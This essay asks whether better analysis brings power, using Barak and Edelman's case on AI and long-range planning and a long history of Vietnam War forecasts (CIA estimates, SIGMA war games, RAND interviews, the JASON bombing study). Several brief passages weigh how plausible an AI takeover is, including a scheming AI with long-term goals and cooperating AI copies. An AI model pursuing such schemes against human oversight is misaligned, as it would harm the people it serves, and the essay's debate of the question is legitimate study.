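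Acemoglu is right that some knowledge comes only from trying things, but a central planner with good software could run trials too. A bigger obstacle is that people may want to hide what they know from the planner. A till records every sale whatever the customer thinks about it, but a villager who knows which neighbours are feeding guerrillas may be risking his life by telling anyone, and more computing power at headquarters won't reveal what he keeps to himself. Hayek's limit has probably weakened a good deal in retailing and much less in civil wars.

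### Friction

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used the word "friction" for whatever makes real war harder than war on paper, such as false reports, broken equipment and exhausted men. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus applies the idea to clever planners in general. He considers other people, including those on the planner's own side, the greatest source of friction.

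His main example is Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which Putin planned largely in secret with a small circle of loyalists. He depended on the Russian secret services' networks inside Ukraine to tell him who would fight, to line up collaborators and to stir up unrest before the troops arrived. But informants, spies and senior officers each had reason to please the people above them, and nobody had the power to contradict Putin, so he heard what he wanted to hear.

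Elkus adds a peacetime example, the Covid-19 pandemic. American public health agencies and universities had far more information and expertise than any individual, yet they could not get large parts of the public to wear masks. Besides designing a good policy, they needed to do the harder work of predicting how millions of people would react to it and dealing with that reaction. Uber and Lyft drivers learned to collude against the software that managed them by coordinating to trigger surge prices.

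The Putin example is weaker evidence against intelligence than it looks. Someone who knows that his subordinates fear him can discount their reports or look for independent ones, and a better reasoner might have done so. The failure could equally have been institutional, since an adviser with the standing to disagree might have stopped him. The mask example is better evidence because the agencies' problem was compliance rather than ignorance.

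Friction also affects both sides in a conflict. Cortés needed tens of thousands of allies with aims of their own, and he got them. Elkus says his objections do not decisively refute the fear of an AI takeover. He complains that in the usual stories the humans meet friction while the machine's plans go smoothly.

Friction matters most when a plan depends on many people. The Admiralty could simply order larger convoys, whereas public health officials needed almost everybody to cooperate. If a plan needs ten people to do their parts, and each is 90% likely to do so independently of the others, the chance that all ten will is only 35%. With twenty people, it is 12%. Better analysis can help by finding a plan that needs fewer people or has backups.

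### The adviser and the chief executive

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, written in late 2022, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accepted that AI would come to reason far better than people do. But they doubted that this would make AI much better at long-range planning, because of chaos and the unpredictability of large groups.

They divide goals by how soon anyone can judge the result. Designing a bridge, writing software or choosing shares for next week is a short-term goal, because people can assess the product on its own merits. Maximising a company's value over a decade, or a country's GDP over a generation, is a long-term goal, because nobody can be confident that a plan for it is any good until they have carried it out.

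Barak and Edelman expect the value of skill to rise and then fall as forecasts look further ahead. Events in the very near future are easy to predict, so simple rules do nearly as well as sophisticated ones. Further out, data and reasoning make a big difference. Further still, the future becomes so unpredictable that the best model cannot beat a rule of thumb. They cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to concentrate on questions in the middle range. They also cite the test scores of Swedish leaders, which are weaker evidence.

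Barak and Edelman imagine two ways for a company to use AI. In the first, an AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and can explain its recommendation in terms of something measurable, for example "sell this product at a loss to gain market share". People make the decision and check what happens. In the second, an AI chief executive chooses an entire strategy. The strategy may have no short explanation, like a chess program's decision to sacrifice its queen because of millions of possible continuations, and it may work only if the company follows it to the end. The directors would have to trust the AI blindly, and Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work outside games.

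They therefore think a scheming AI with long-term goals should be compared with people who have their own AI with short-term goals for engineering, hacking and defence, rather than with people alone. If long-range planning gave the scheming AI only a small advantage, it might not win.

Their argument also covers training. An AI that learns by trial and error needs to succeed sometimes to learn what success involves. If every step of a plan has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 170 gets through a hundred steps. A government cannot rerun a war to get more attempts, the way a chess program can play millions of games and return to any position.

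### Small advantages over many steps

One reply is that small advantages add up. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how many steps of a long task a language model can complete before it makes a mistake. If it gets each step right with probability p, its chance of completing H steps without error is pᴴ. The number of steps it can complete with probability s is therefore about ln(s) / ln(p). For an even chance of success, a model that is 99% accurate at each step can complete about 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate about 693.

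The formula assumes the same small chance of a mistake at every step, whatever happened before, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the task that can be completed ten times as long. On the pinball table, each bounce multiplies the existing error, so cutting the starting error to a tenth adds only 1.4 bounces.

Sinha and colleagues tested that assumption by having models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were in their context. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering. The best of these, a version of GPT-5, completed more than 2,100 steps, compared with 432 for the next best.

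This is good evidence that AI can carry out long tasks. It is weaker evidence about long-term goals in Barak and Edelman's sense, because every sum has a right answer that someone could check at once. The paper also cites a finding that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months, but people can also test software before they rely on it. In a long war, it may be years before anyone knows whether an early decision was right.

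Repetition can also turn a slight edge into a reliable one. Someone with a 52% chance of winning each of a thousand independent, equal bets has about a 90% chance of finishing ahead. This helps a trader or a convoy analyst, who makes many similar decisions, but not a government making a single, very large decision about whether to enter a war.

The more serious problem for Barak and Edelman is that an actor may succeed over the long run without forecasting that far ahead. It is possible to guess that money, allies and good information will be useful over the next ten years without foreseeing what will happen in them. A chief executive, human or artificial, could collect these by taking one measurable step at a time, as the adviser recommends, and changing course whenever something went wrong. Their argument still gives good reason to doubt elaborate schemes that work only if everyone responds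 as predicted.

### How close people are to the ceiling

Even if everyone's foresight has a limit, that does not show that people have reached it. AI Impacts illustrates this with three games. Almost anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so there is no room to do better. Chess had plenty of room for improvement, and computers have beaten the best humans since 1997. A pinball's path among the bumpers is so unpredictable that even an ideal player could not plan far ahead. A superior intelligence would therefore gain little in tic-tac-toe or pinball, but many human tasks may be more like chess.

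AI Impacts finds Barak and Edelman's conclusion unlikely, though it shares their interest in chaos. People are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and intelligence can give some advantage even in a chaotic system. The argument from chaos may also prove too much, since the weather and the behaviour of crowds were just as unpredictable for early humans, who still came to dominate other animals.

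A planner can win without foreseeing everything, as long as the rival foresees less. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues that battles and elections are too complex for any intelligence to understand and control perfectly. That is probably true, but if one army can forecast the weather four days ahead and its enemy only three, the first has a better chance of choosing the right day to attack, even though neither can forecast next month's weather.

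The same limits apply to predicting individuals. AI Impacts reports that chaos in networks of neurons can develop in less than a second, so even an extremely detailed simulation of someone's brain might soon diverge from the original. This would make it harder to control a person precisely. But con artists manipulate people without simulating their brains, and they can succeed even if some of their targets aren't fooled.

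Analysis is therefore most limited when a government can try a plan only once, the plan depends on many unwilling people, and its failure becomes clear only when it is too late to change. Where a government can experiment, measure the results and give orders to the people involved, better analysis should still bring more power, and chaos theory gives no reason to think that human analysts have already found most of the possible gains.

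## The case that institutions and authority decide whether analysis becomes power

Analysts seldom give orders. They hand their work to someone who may ignore it or act on it, and other people then have to carry out the decision. Thomson (1968), who had worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House, asked in *How Could Vietnam Happen* how American policy-makers of "superior ability, sound training, and high ideals" had produced such a damaging policy. On the institutional view, their failure did not come from a lack of ability.

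### Presidents who knew the odds

Gelb and Betts (1979), in *The Irony of Vietnam*, argued from government documents that presidents escalated the war knowing that their policy would probably fail, because they thought they could not let South Vietnam fall to communism. They held back from all-out war because it might bring in China or the Soviet Union. Most critics thought the United States had blundered into Vietnam because its leaders misjudged the war, but in Gelb and Betts's account the presidents had heard the dissenters and considered the alternatives. The book is subtitled "The System Worked" because the government had produced the kind of policy its leaders' beliefs required.

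According to Betts's *Misadventure Revisited* (1983), Johnson's generals told him in 1967 that the war would drag on indecisively with the troops he had, but might last three years with 95,000 more, or two years with 195,000 more. He approved 55,000. That made little sense as a plan for winning, but Johnson was also protecting the Great Society, his programme of domestic reforms. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices*, he believed that Congress would have killed it if he had backed away from Vietnam in 1965. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, called Vietnam "an American political problem, not a geopolitical or cosmic matter" (quoted in Small Wars Journal).

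A gamble with poor odds can be reasonable if it might prevent a terrible loss. Suppose that escalating does harm C, losing South Vietnam does harm L, and escalating has a probability p of preventing that loss. A president who wants to minimize expected harm should escalate if pL is greater than C. If p is 10%, escalation makes sense when L is twenty times C, but not when it is five times C.

Misjudging the stakes of a war can do as much damage as misjudging the odds of winning it. Presidents thought the stakes in Vietnam were enormous because they believed in the domino theory, which held that if Vietnam fell, the rest of Asia would soon follow. In a preface to the 2016 edition of *The Irony of Vietnam*, Gelb wrote that this conviction overrode everything else. Johnson sent Clark Clifford, who became Secretary of Defense in 1968, to visit the countries supposedly at risk. Clifford found them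 so unworried that he turned against the war. Gelb and Betts may have shown that presidents understood their chances of winning, but the presidents' estimate of the consequences of defeat looks like bad analysis.

### Organisations that fought the war they knew

In Gelb and Betts's account, presidents got roughly the Vietnam policy they chose, but Komer thought their orders often changed as they passed down through the government. American policy emphasised political and rural programmes against the insurgents as early as 1955, but the government did not try them on a large scale until 1967. Komer quotes General Maxwell Taylor, a former ambassador to Saigon, who found it easy to decide what to do in Vietnam but almost impossible to get it done in time.

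Komer argues that large organisations do what they already know how to do. The army had trained to fight the Russians in Central Europe, so it fought that way in Vietnam. The Air Force and Navy preferred expensive Phantom jets to propeller aircraft, because using Phantoms helped them get more. John Vann, an American adviser in Vietnam, complained, "We have one year's experience twelve times over." Soldiers normally served for twelve months, and most combat commanders held their posts for six, so they left almost as soon as they had learned their jobs.

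Nobody below the president was in charge of the whole war. In 1961 the Deputy Secretary of Defense proposed a presidential task force that he would lead. The State Department did not want an ambassador reporting to the task force, and it shrank to an ordinary working group. Before 1969, hardly any official above the rank of colonel or office director worked on Vietnam full-time.

Komer was explaining the failure of a war he had helped to run. As its spokesman he had "bubbled with optimism", according to The American Interest (2006). But he blamed more than bureaucracy. He thought the weakness of the Saigon government was perhaps the greatest constraint of all, and that Americans had repeatedly underestimated the enemy.

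The pacification programme in South Vietnam is a partial test of the argument that institutions and authority decide whether analysis becomes power. Advice on fighting guerrillas had been available for years before the United States put its civilian and military advisers into one organisation, with more resources, in 1967. Betts reports major gains in rural prosperity, road security and control of the population between the Tet offensive of 1968 and the spring of 1972. The reorganisation explains only part of these gains, because the communists had also lost heavily in 1968. The gains did not last, because a programme for securing villages could not stop North Vietnamese tanks in 1975.

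### A say in budgets but not in strategy

Enthoven and his former colleague K. Wayne Smith defended the Pentagon's analysts in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). They argued that systems analysis had shaped military spending, which American Heritage also says, but that nobody had insisted on a systematic study of the war itself. According to Time's *Books*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, dismissed the informal studies Enthoven offered.

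Komer quotes the two men's reasons. A staff officer who argued for a different strategy could expect to lose promotions. The Joint Chiefs received vast amounts of data from Vietnam but used it to follow daily events and argue for whatever Westmoreland wanted. They had no group to analyse it until late 1967, and then did not let the group examine basic questions. Even a rough budget by purpose showed that in the 1968 fiscal year the United States and South Vietnam spent almost $14 billion on bombing and offensive operations, about sixteen times as much as on pacification and reconstruction.

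Komer's comparison of the air and ground wars is better evidence than the analysts' own testimony. Bombing North Vietnam risked bringing China or the Soviet Union into the war, so leaders wanted it studied closely, and several military and civilian agencies studied it. Komer thinks their work had considerable influence in 1968, when Johnson stopped bombing the North and moved the effort to the supply routes through Laos. The ground war got much less study. This suggests analysis had influence where leaders had a strong reason to ask for it. But Komer adds that air operations were easier to analyse and that airmen had more experience of such studies, so leaders' demand was not the only difference.

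A headquarters can also demand more information than it can use. The military historian Martin van Creveld, in *Command in War* (1985), criticised American headquarters in Vietnam for this. He concluded from campaigns since Napoleon that armies have usually improved command more by working around the limits of the technology they had than by adopting advanced technology. For example, a general who lets junior officers decide more for themselves needs fewer reports. With a bigger computer, he may be tempted to ask for more reports, which people in the field must stop to write.

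*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, makes a similar argument about AI. In business, AI has had plentiful data, many chances to train and a stable legal order, but wars rarely offer any of these. Armed forces that adopt AI will probably need more procedures to make it work, and may end up with more administration than they can manage.

### Trust, authority and groups

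Patel's May 2026 essay applies the institutional view to power in general. He points out that physicists do not run the world, and argues that people become powerful mostly by having enough authority and trust to get others to work with them. His example is Donald Trump, whose power comes from a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate.

Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build a global empire. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that test scores predict a person's income only modestly but are strongly correlated with how well countries do. That correlation is weak evidence about causes, because richer countries can afford the schooling and nutrition that raise scores.

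Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete human ones in ordinary business, rather than a single AI to outwit everybody. A reader of Patel's essay replied that thousands of nearly identical copies of one AI could work together. If they cooperated well, they might gain the advantages that Patel attributes to societies, though they would still need people's trust or a way to do without it.

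### What Swedish test scores show

Sweden has unusually good data on whether powerful people are more intelligent, because its army used to test nearly all young men, mostly at 18. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) matched the scores of men born between 1951 and 1980 to their later occupations. The men took a written reasoning test, which gave them a cognitive score from 1 to 9. A psychologist then interviewed those who scored at least 5 and gave them a leadership score on the same scale. The average on each is just over 5.

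| Occupation in 2011 | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Council candidates who lost | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
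| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

Barak and Edelman use the cognitive scores to argue that societies do not choose their cleverest people as leaders. Doctors score one point higher than members of parliament, about half a standard deviation, and 0.7 points higher than the heads of large companies.

But the same cognitive scores rise with rank, from losing candidates to members of parliament and from heads of small companies to heads of large ones. Family background doesn't explain most of this, since the gap in scores between elected politicians and their brothers was 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the population. The reasoning that the test measures, or something that goes with it, seems to help people rise.

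The comparison with doctors is harder to interpret, because many doctors may never have wanted to be mayor. The scores also don't measure what anyone achieved in office. Swedish mayors mostly run schools, child care and care for the elderly, so their experience may not apply to wartime leaders. The top score of 9 covers the best 4% of men, so the test cannot distinguish a very able person from an exceptional one, or show what an intelligence far beyond the human range could do. But the data do show that a high score is not enough to put someone in charge.

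### Could a better adviser have got through?

If a leader refuses to listen, the adviser may have failed too. A more foresighted adviser would predict the refusal and look for an argument that worked. By 1967 Johnson had heard many warnings about how badly the war might go. He needed a way out that would not wreck his domestic programme, and an adviser who found one might have changed his mind. Task & Purpose's *How A Failure Of Decision-Making* compares presidents and their advisers to climbers near the top of Everest, so fixed on the summit that they overlook the danger. An adviser who recognised that fixation could plan around it.

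Even so, challenging official policy would have been difficult. Lee (2010), in *Knowledge Was Power in Vietnam*, points out that sceptics needed a credible alternative policy, which required detailed information that the military tightly controlled. He also quotes an account of Senator Mike Mansfield, a close friend of President Kennedy, reporting back from Vietnam. Kennedy grew angry and asked, "Do you expect me to take this at face value?" Mansfield reminded him that the president had asked him to go, and Kennedy said he would read the report again.

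Mansfield also had more potential allies than was apparent. Hughes, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau from 1963 to 1969, writes in *INR's Vietnam Study in Context* that many prominent officials suppressed strong private doubts out of patriotism, political loyalty or concern for their careers. A more perceptive adviser might have turned intelligence into power by finding these officials and bringing them together.

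Betts suggests that Johnson and his advisers might have acted differently if they had known for sure in early 1965 that gradually increasing the pressure would fail. No honest analyst can promise that kind of certainty about a war, and a president who hears that a plan has a 70% chance of failing can still hope to be lucky. Here the limits of prediction make the institutional problem worse, because uncertainty makes it easier for a leader to believe what suits him.

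Superiors can also give authority to analysts whose work they value, and can take it away just as easily. Enthoven owed his influence over the defence budget to McNamara. Komer started as a CIA analyst, and in 1966 Johnson made him a special assistant with power to supervise the civilian side of the war, not just coordinate it. Johnson then sent him to Saigon to run pacification, and after Komer left, in effect downgraded his old White House post.

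### Bad institutions or an unpredictable world

The institutional view is hard to disprove because, after almost any failure, someone can find a memo that predicted it and an official who ignored the memo. Large governments produce so many forecasts that some will be right by luck. If twenty analysts each pick at random from five equally likely outcomes, there is a 99% chance that at least one will be right.

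A fair test must include all the forecasts made before the result, not just the famous ones. If the analysts as a group beat a simple baseline, or the same analysts were repeatedly right, and leaders still did the opposite, then institutions were probably to blame. If nobody could have told the good forecasts from the bad ones in advance, giving analysts more authority would not have helped. The warnings about Vietnam and those before the 2026 war with Iran both need this test.

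The Admiralty ignored Appleyard's mathematical work on convoys in 1918 but acted on Blackett's similar work in the Second World War, and more ships survived. Authority clearly mattered in that case. But some critics of planned economies would expect planners to fail even when they can enforce almost any plan, and a lack of authority could not explain such failures. Lindemann had influence with the prime minister in 1942, and he was still wrong about German morale.

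## Did the analysts in Vietnam fail, or were they overruled?

The analysts' most influential forecast about Vietnam was also one of their worst. In July 1962 General Paul Harkins, the American commander in Saigon, told McNamara that South Vietnam could eliminate the Viet Cong as a significant force about a year after its army became fully operational. To be safe, McNamara allowed three years, until late 1965, and ordered plans to bring American advisers home. Harkins relied on American and South Vietnamese officers' reports, which tended to become more optimistic at each level of command.

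The CIA's Office of National Estimates, which drafted the intelligence agencies' joint forecasts, the National Intelligence Estimates, was less hopeful. Harold Ford, a former member of the office, recounts in his official history, *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, that in its draft of February 1963 the office predicted a long and costly struggle, and blamed weak leadership, low morale and distrust between peasants and soldiers. John McCone, the director of the CIA, rejected the draft and told the office to consult "the people who know Vietnam best", most of whom were running the war. Harkins wanted the estimate to recognise "steady and notable progress", and the Pacific commander, Admiral Harry Felt, complained that its passages on brutality by South Vietnamese troops repeated charges made by Radio Hanoi.

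The final version, of 17 April, began by stating that communist progress "has been blunted" and that the situation was improving. Three weeks later riots broke out in the city of Hue, and in November South Vietnamese generals overthrew and murdered their president, Ngo Dinh Diem. McCone apologised to the head of the office. McCone had been pessimistic himself in 1962, and Ford thinks he lost confidence in his analysts because they had judged that September that the Soviet Union was unlikely to place missiles in Cuba. That was a sensible reason to doubt them, although they were right about Vietnam.

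### Five tests of the case for bombing

By early 1964 South Vietnam was close to collapse. Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, expected that bombing North Vietnam, or even threatening to, would make Hanoi call off the war in the South. He reasoned that Hanoi had built some industry it would not want to lose, and that it would be afraid of becoming a dependency of China. He also thought the Soviet Union and China might want to calm things down to avoid a wider war. Officials examined this idea at least five times between February and November 1964.

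Robert Johnson, a State Department official, led the first study, with a team of 12 from the State and Defense Departments, the Joint Staff, the CIA and the government's overseas information agency. They finished on 1 March. They thought Hanoi was unlikely to call off the war even if bombing seriously damaged its economy. At best, Hanoi might temporarily reduce its support, giving Saigon some time to improve. They warned that if bombing failed, the United States might be worse off than if it had never tried, because it would have committed itself more deeply. Rostow told Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, that bombing could work, and Ford found no sign that Rostow mentioned the team's disagreement. On 17 March President Johnson ordered the armed forces to prepare to bomb the North at short notice.

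The same order made the domino theory official policy. Some weeks later the White House asked the CIA's Board of National Estimates to assess the theory. The board replied on 9 June that, with the possible exception of Cambodia, the rest of the region would probably not fall quickly. This was a good forecast, since Communists took power in Laos and Cambodia in 1975 but not in Thailand, Malaysia or the Philippines. However, those countries had had eleven more years to grow stronger, so the outcome isn't a clean test of the forecast. McCone disagreed with his board and told the president in September that losing Vietnam would mean losing Southeast Asia.

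### The SIGMA war games

The Pentagon also tested the case for bombing with the SIGMA games, a series of political and military simulations that ran from 1962 to 1967. The Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report* describes a two-move game played on 6–9 April 1964 by three teams of about 15 players. Blue played the United States and Red played North Vietnam. The scenario started from the crisis in the South, and Blue escalated against the North. The umpires used their own judgement instead of fixed rules to decide what each move achieved, a method the agency called free adjudication.

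Ford took part in the game. Most of the players were lieutenant colonels, colonels, brigadier generals or civilians of similar rank, and some on Blue firmly believed in air power. But Red responded to the bombing by sending more troops south. This left Blue to either greatly expand the war and risk a Chinese intervention, as in Korea, or back down and lose prestige.

Ford and a colleague were so worried that they wrote to McCone, arguing that most of the Viet Cong's strength came from inside South Vietnam, so cutting off northern help would not guarantee victory. They also thought the game had underestimated how strongly Congress and the public would react. George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, asked Rusk why the government was still considering air attacks after a war game had shown they would not work, but Ford found no reply.

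More senior officials, including McGeorge Bundy and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, played SIGMA II in September. According to Kempster's *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (1985), General Earle Wheeler led the team playing North Vietnam. This game ended in stalemate. On the game's calendar, the player acting as president sent Marines to South Vietnam on 26 February 1965, ten days before President Johnson actually did.

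Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, report that the games produced nearly the same results even when the scenario, rules and players changed. But LeMay, Bundy and McNamara all attacked the games as useless and biased. One complaint was that they gave too little weight to air power. McNamara objected that they overemphasised human emotions at the expense of rational calculations of damage. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to the president.

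The critics had a point about the method, because when umpires decide what bombing achieves, the result depends heavily on what they already think about bombing, and repeating the game doesn't remove that bias. But damage calculations could not show how the North Vietnamese would respond, and a team whose job was to beat the Americans at least had to think about it.

Schneider and Ganz also count McCone among the players whose confidence in bombing fell, which is hard to reconcile with Ford's account. A former aide told Ford that McCone hated all war games and went to only one session of SIGMA II, which he attended because other senior people would be there. The next spring, McCone urged the president to bomb harder.

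### The decision to bomb

The intelligence agencies reconsidered Rostow's idea in an estimate of 9 October. They softened their earlier doubts and judged that gradually increasing air attacks would probably lead Hanoi to suspend its attacks in the South for a time, then resume them. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, expecting Hanoi to step up its attacks instead. On 1 November the Viet Cong destroyed five American bombers at Bien Hoa airfield, near Saigon. General Bruce Palmer, whom Ford quotes, later called the estimate "dead wrong".

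Palmer's verdict is a little unfair, since the estimate was about what would happen once the United States was bombing regularly, and the real test of that came only in 1965. The Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war (excerpted in Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online (National Archives Site)*), allow that the escalation may have stunned the communists at first, but report no immediate improvement in the South's security. The estimate still looks wrong, though less badly wrong than Palmer thought.

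After Bien Hoa, the president asked William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state and McGeorge's brother, to lead a group on how to attack the North, not whether to. A panel of intelligence officers within the group nevertheless advised that bombing would probably fail, for three reasons. Hanoi's leaders believed they could wear down America's will to stay. Most North Vietnamese lived in farming villages that supplied most of their own needs, so losing factories would not change their lives much. And Hanoi probably expected international pressure to make the Americans stop.

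Rusk, McNamara and William Bundy left these doubts out when they briefed the president on 19 November, and the group also left them out of its final report. One of the report's options was a "slow squeeze" of gradually increasing air strikes, which was essentially what the United States began a few months later.

Johnson already shared the analysts' doubts about bombing, so hearing them might not have changed what he did. On 30 December 1964 he cabled his ambassador in Saigon, "I have never felt that this war will be won from the air." But unlike the analysts, he concluded that he might need to send more soldiers. In February 1965 the Viet Cong killed eight Americans at Pleiku. By 9 March American aircraft were bombing the North and 3,500 Marines had landed in the South.

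McCone's record shows how hard it was to tell good advice from bad at the time. In April 1965 he accurately warned that American troops would be "mired down in combat in the jungle" in a war they could not win. But in May 1964 he had said that air attacks might be decisive on their own, and that the public and Congress would not support sending troops under any conditions. The public did support sending troops at first. McCone and the CIA's chief lawyer had also doubted that Congress would pass a meaningful resolution backing military action, but it did so in August 1964. His April 1965 advice was to bomb suddenly and heavily. Clark Clifford, whom Johnson asked for a second opinion, thought that if only bombing on that scale could prevent defeat, the United States should not escalate at all.

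### RAND's interviews with prisoners and defectors

While the Pentagon ran war games, RAND was asking captured guerrillas why they fought. Its first study drew on 145 interviews with prisoners, defectors and suspects between July and December 1964, according to RAND. Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell, who ran the study, concluded that the Viet Cong were disciplined and committed, and that many believed they were fighting for social justice and land for the peasants. The two researchers described the movement as an alternative government that already ruled much of the countryside, and thought American and South Vietnamese firepower was driving peasants to join it.

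*Roundtable on Mai Elliott. RAND in Southeast Asia* (Martini, Brigham and colleagues, 2010) discusses how officials received the findings. General Westmoreland listened carefully and asked whether the Viet Cong believed in God. His staff refused to accept that peasants could be angry with Americans who offered them roads and electricity. In Washington, Harry Rowen, a Pentagon official who had helped to fund the work, recalled telling his superior, John McNaughton, that they had signed up with the side that was going to lose. McNaughton agreed, but he already believed the United States had to show its allies it was willing to fight, even if it failed, and the findings gave him no reason to change his mind.

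Some of RAND's managers wanted results that officials could use. Leon Goure, an expert on the Soviet Union, took over the project and looked for the Viet Cong's weaknesses. *Some Impressions of Viet Cong Vulnerabilities* (Goure and Thomson, 1965) used interviews with prisoners and defectors to study how increased military activity was affecting the guerrillas and how propaganda might exploit this. Goure claimed he could not find a single case of someone joining the Viet Cong directly because bombs or shells had hurt civilians. He thought villagers blamed the guerrillas for attracting the bombs. RAND's budget for research on Vietnam rose from $100,000 to $1 million, and much of the new money came from the Air Force. Goure regularly briefed McNamara, Congress and reporters, and Rostow used his findings in speeches he wrote for the president.

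Failing to find a man who had joined after a raid was weak evidence, because everyone in the sample was a prisoner, a suspect or a defector, and anyone still fighting could not appear in it. The people interviewed also had good reason not to complain about American bombs, since their interviewers worked for the Americans. Zasloff and Donnell's interviews had similar problems, but prisoners who wanted to please their captors were unlikely to exaggerate their commitment to the enemy's cause, so their statements of commitment deserve more trust.

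Other researchers at RAND thought Goure was misreading the interviews. In September 1966 Konrad Kellen asked him whether anyone could guarantee that villagers would not join the Viet Cong after a bombing. Gus Shubert, a RAND manager, went to Saigon to check the work and judged the methods shabby and the conclusions untrustworthy. Even Westmoreland found Goure's optimism a bit extreme. RAND removed him from Vietnam in April 1967, two years into the bombing of the North. In a later note, RAND (1975) admitted that readers can find "totally different implications" for American operations in its interview reports.

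### Rolling Thunder and the oil strikes

Rolling Thunder, the bombing campaign against North Vietnam, began with about one mission a week, and the White House apparently expected quick results, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rolling Thunder*. After a month with no response from Hanoi, officials became less optimistic. They increasingly justified the bombing as a way to stop men and supplies from moving south, though many still hoped it would break Hanoi's will.

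The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to destroy North Vietnam's oil stores. In March 1966 they called this the most important action the president had not yet approved, and promised that it would directly affect the movement south. Rostow supported them in May, citing the results of attacks on Germany's oil in the Second World War. But Germany was an industrial power that needed fuel for tanks and aircraft, whereas North Vietnam used less than 5% of its fuel for the trucks that carried supplies through Laos.

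The intelligence agencies were more accurate this time. In February they estimated that heavier bombing, including attacks on oil, would not prevent Hanoi from supporting more fighting in 1966. The CIA's *The Role of Airstrikes in Attaining US Objectives in North Vietnam*, a study from March, noted that the flow of men and supplies had increased despite the bombing, which had had no discernible effect on Hanoi's determination. On 8 June the CIA predicted that North Vietnam would replace its large oil depots with a costlier supply system and would be able to keep men and supplies moving, but the president had already decided to go ahead.

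The strikes began on 29 June. By the end of July they had destroyed 70% of the large depots' capacity and cut total storage from about 185,000 tonnes to 75,000. The Pentagon Papers' *Air War in the North* explains why this made so little difference. North Vietnam had been spreading its oil among small underground tanks and drums since the summer of 1965. Tankers anchored offshore and unloaded into barges, usually at night. In September the intelligence agencies reported no evidence of a shortage. Hanoi had also used the attacks to get more aid from China and the Soviet Union. McNamara complained to the Air Force and Navy about the gap between their studies' predictions and the results.

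### The JASON study

McNamara had already asked for an outside opinion. In the spring of 1966 four scientists from Harvard and MIT had offered to study the technical side of the war, and the JASON division of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that worked for the Pentagon, took on the project. The group grew to 67 people, including 20 of the institute's staff. In June, officials from the Pentagon, CIA, State Department and White House briefed them for ten days. The group then split into four teams, which delivered their reports at the end of August. Outside McNamara's office, only Wheeler and Rostow received copies.

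The scientists concluded that as of July 1966 the bombing had had "no measurable direct effect" on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South at its current level. They gave several reasons:

- North Vietnam was mostly a subsistence farming economy with few targets worth bombing. Its main contributions to the war were manpower and a route for weapons made in China and the Soviet Union.
- The forces in the South needed so few supplies from outside that a small fraction of the transport network could carry them.
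- Bombing had done about $86 million of measurable damage. In 1965 alone, North Vietnam had received between $250 million and $400 million in military and economic aid.

The scientists also believed that the campaign's early planners had overestimated how much bombing would disrupt and intimidate North Vietnam, and underestimated how quickly its people would repair the damage and how firmly they would support their government. Lindemann had made a similar mistake about Germany. The scientists accepted that there might be a limit to the fighting Hanoi could sustain under bombing, but saw no basis for saying what it was.

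Airmen blamed the restraints under which they had to fight, which the foreword to *Gradual Failure* (Van Staaveren, 2002), the official Air Force history of the first two years of the bombing, also emphasises. The JASON scientists agreed that political limits had made the bombing less effective. But they doubted that lifting the limits would solve the problem, even if the United States mined the main ports, because the supplies were so small and there were so many ways to move them. They were less able to judge whether sudden, heavy attacks in early 1965 would have shocked Hanoi into giving way. Ford concedes that nobody will ever know, though he doubts that such attacks would have done much for the war in the South.

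The JASON study clearly influenced McNamara. In October 1966 he advised the president to stop increasing the bombing and to build the anti-infiltration barrier of mines and sensors that the scientists had recommended. The Joint Chiefs disagreed with almost all of his advice. In November Johnson ordered that the air war stay at about its existing level. But in February 1967 he approved mining the North's rivers and bombing its main steelworks, and by April American aircraft were attacking power stations and airfields. Later that year, according to the Pentagon Papers, JASON studied the bombing again.

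### How good was the record?

The table covers every formal forecast above on whether bombing would make Hanoi stop the war or seriously reduce its support.

| Forecast | Right about the result? | Right about the reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Johnson's team, March 1964 | Yes | Partly: it emphasised Saigon's weakness, but the North's own army became more important |
| SIGMA I, April 1964 | Yes | Yes: Hanoi responded by sending more troops |
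| SIGMA II, September 1964 | Yes | Unclear |
| Joint estimate, October 1964 | Mostly no: it expected Hanoi to suspend attacks for a time | No |
| William Bundy's panel, November 1964 | Yes | Mostly: its three reasons did not include foreign aid |
| Estimates on the oil strikes, February–June 1966 | Yes | Yes |
| JASON, August 1966 | Yes | Yes, but with over a year of results to study |

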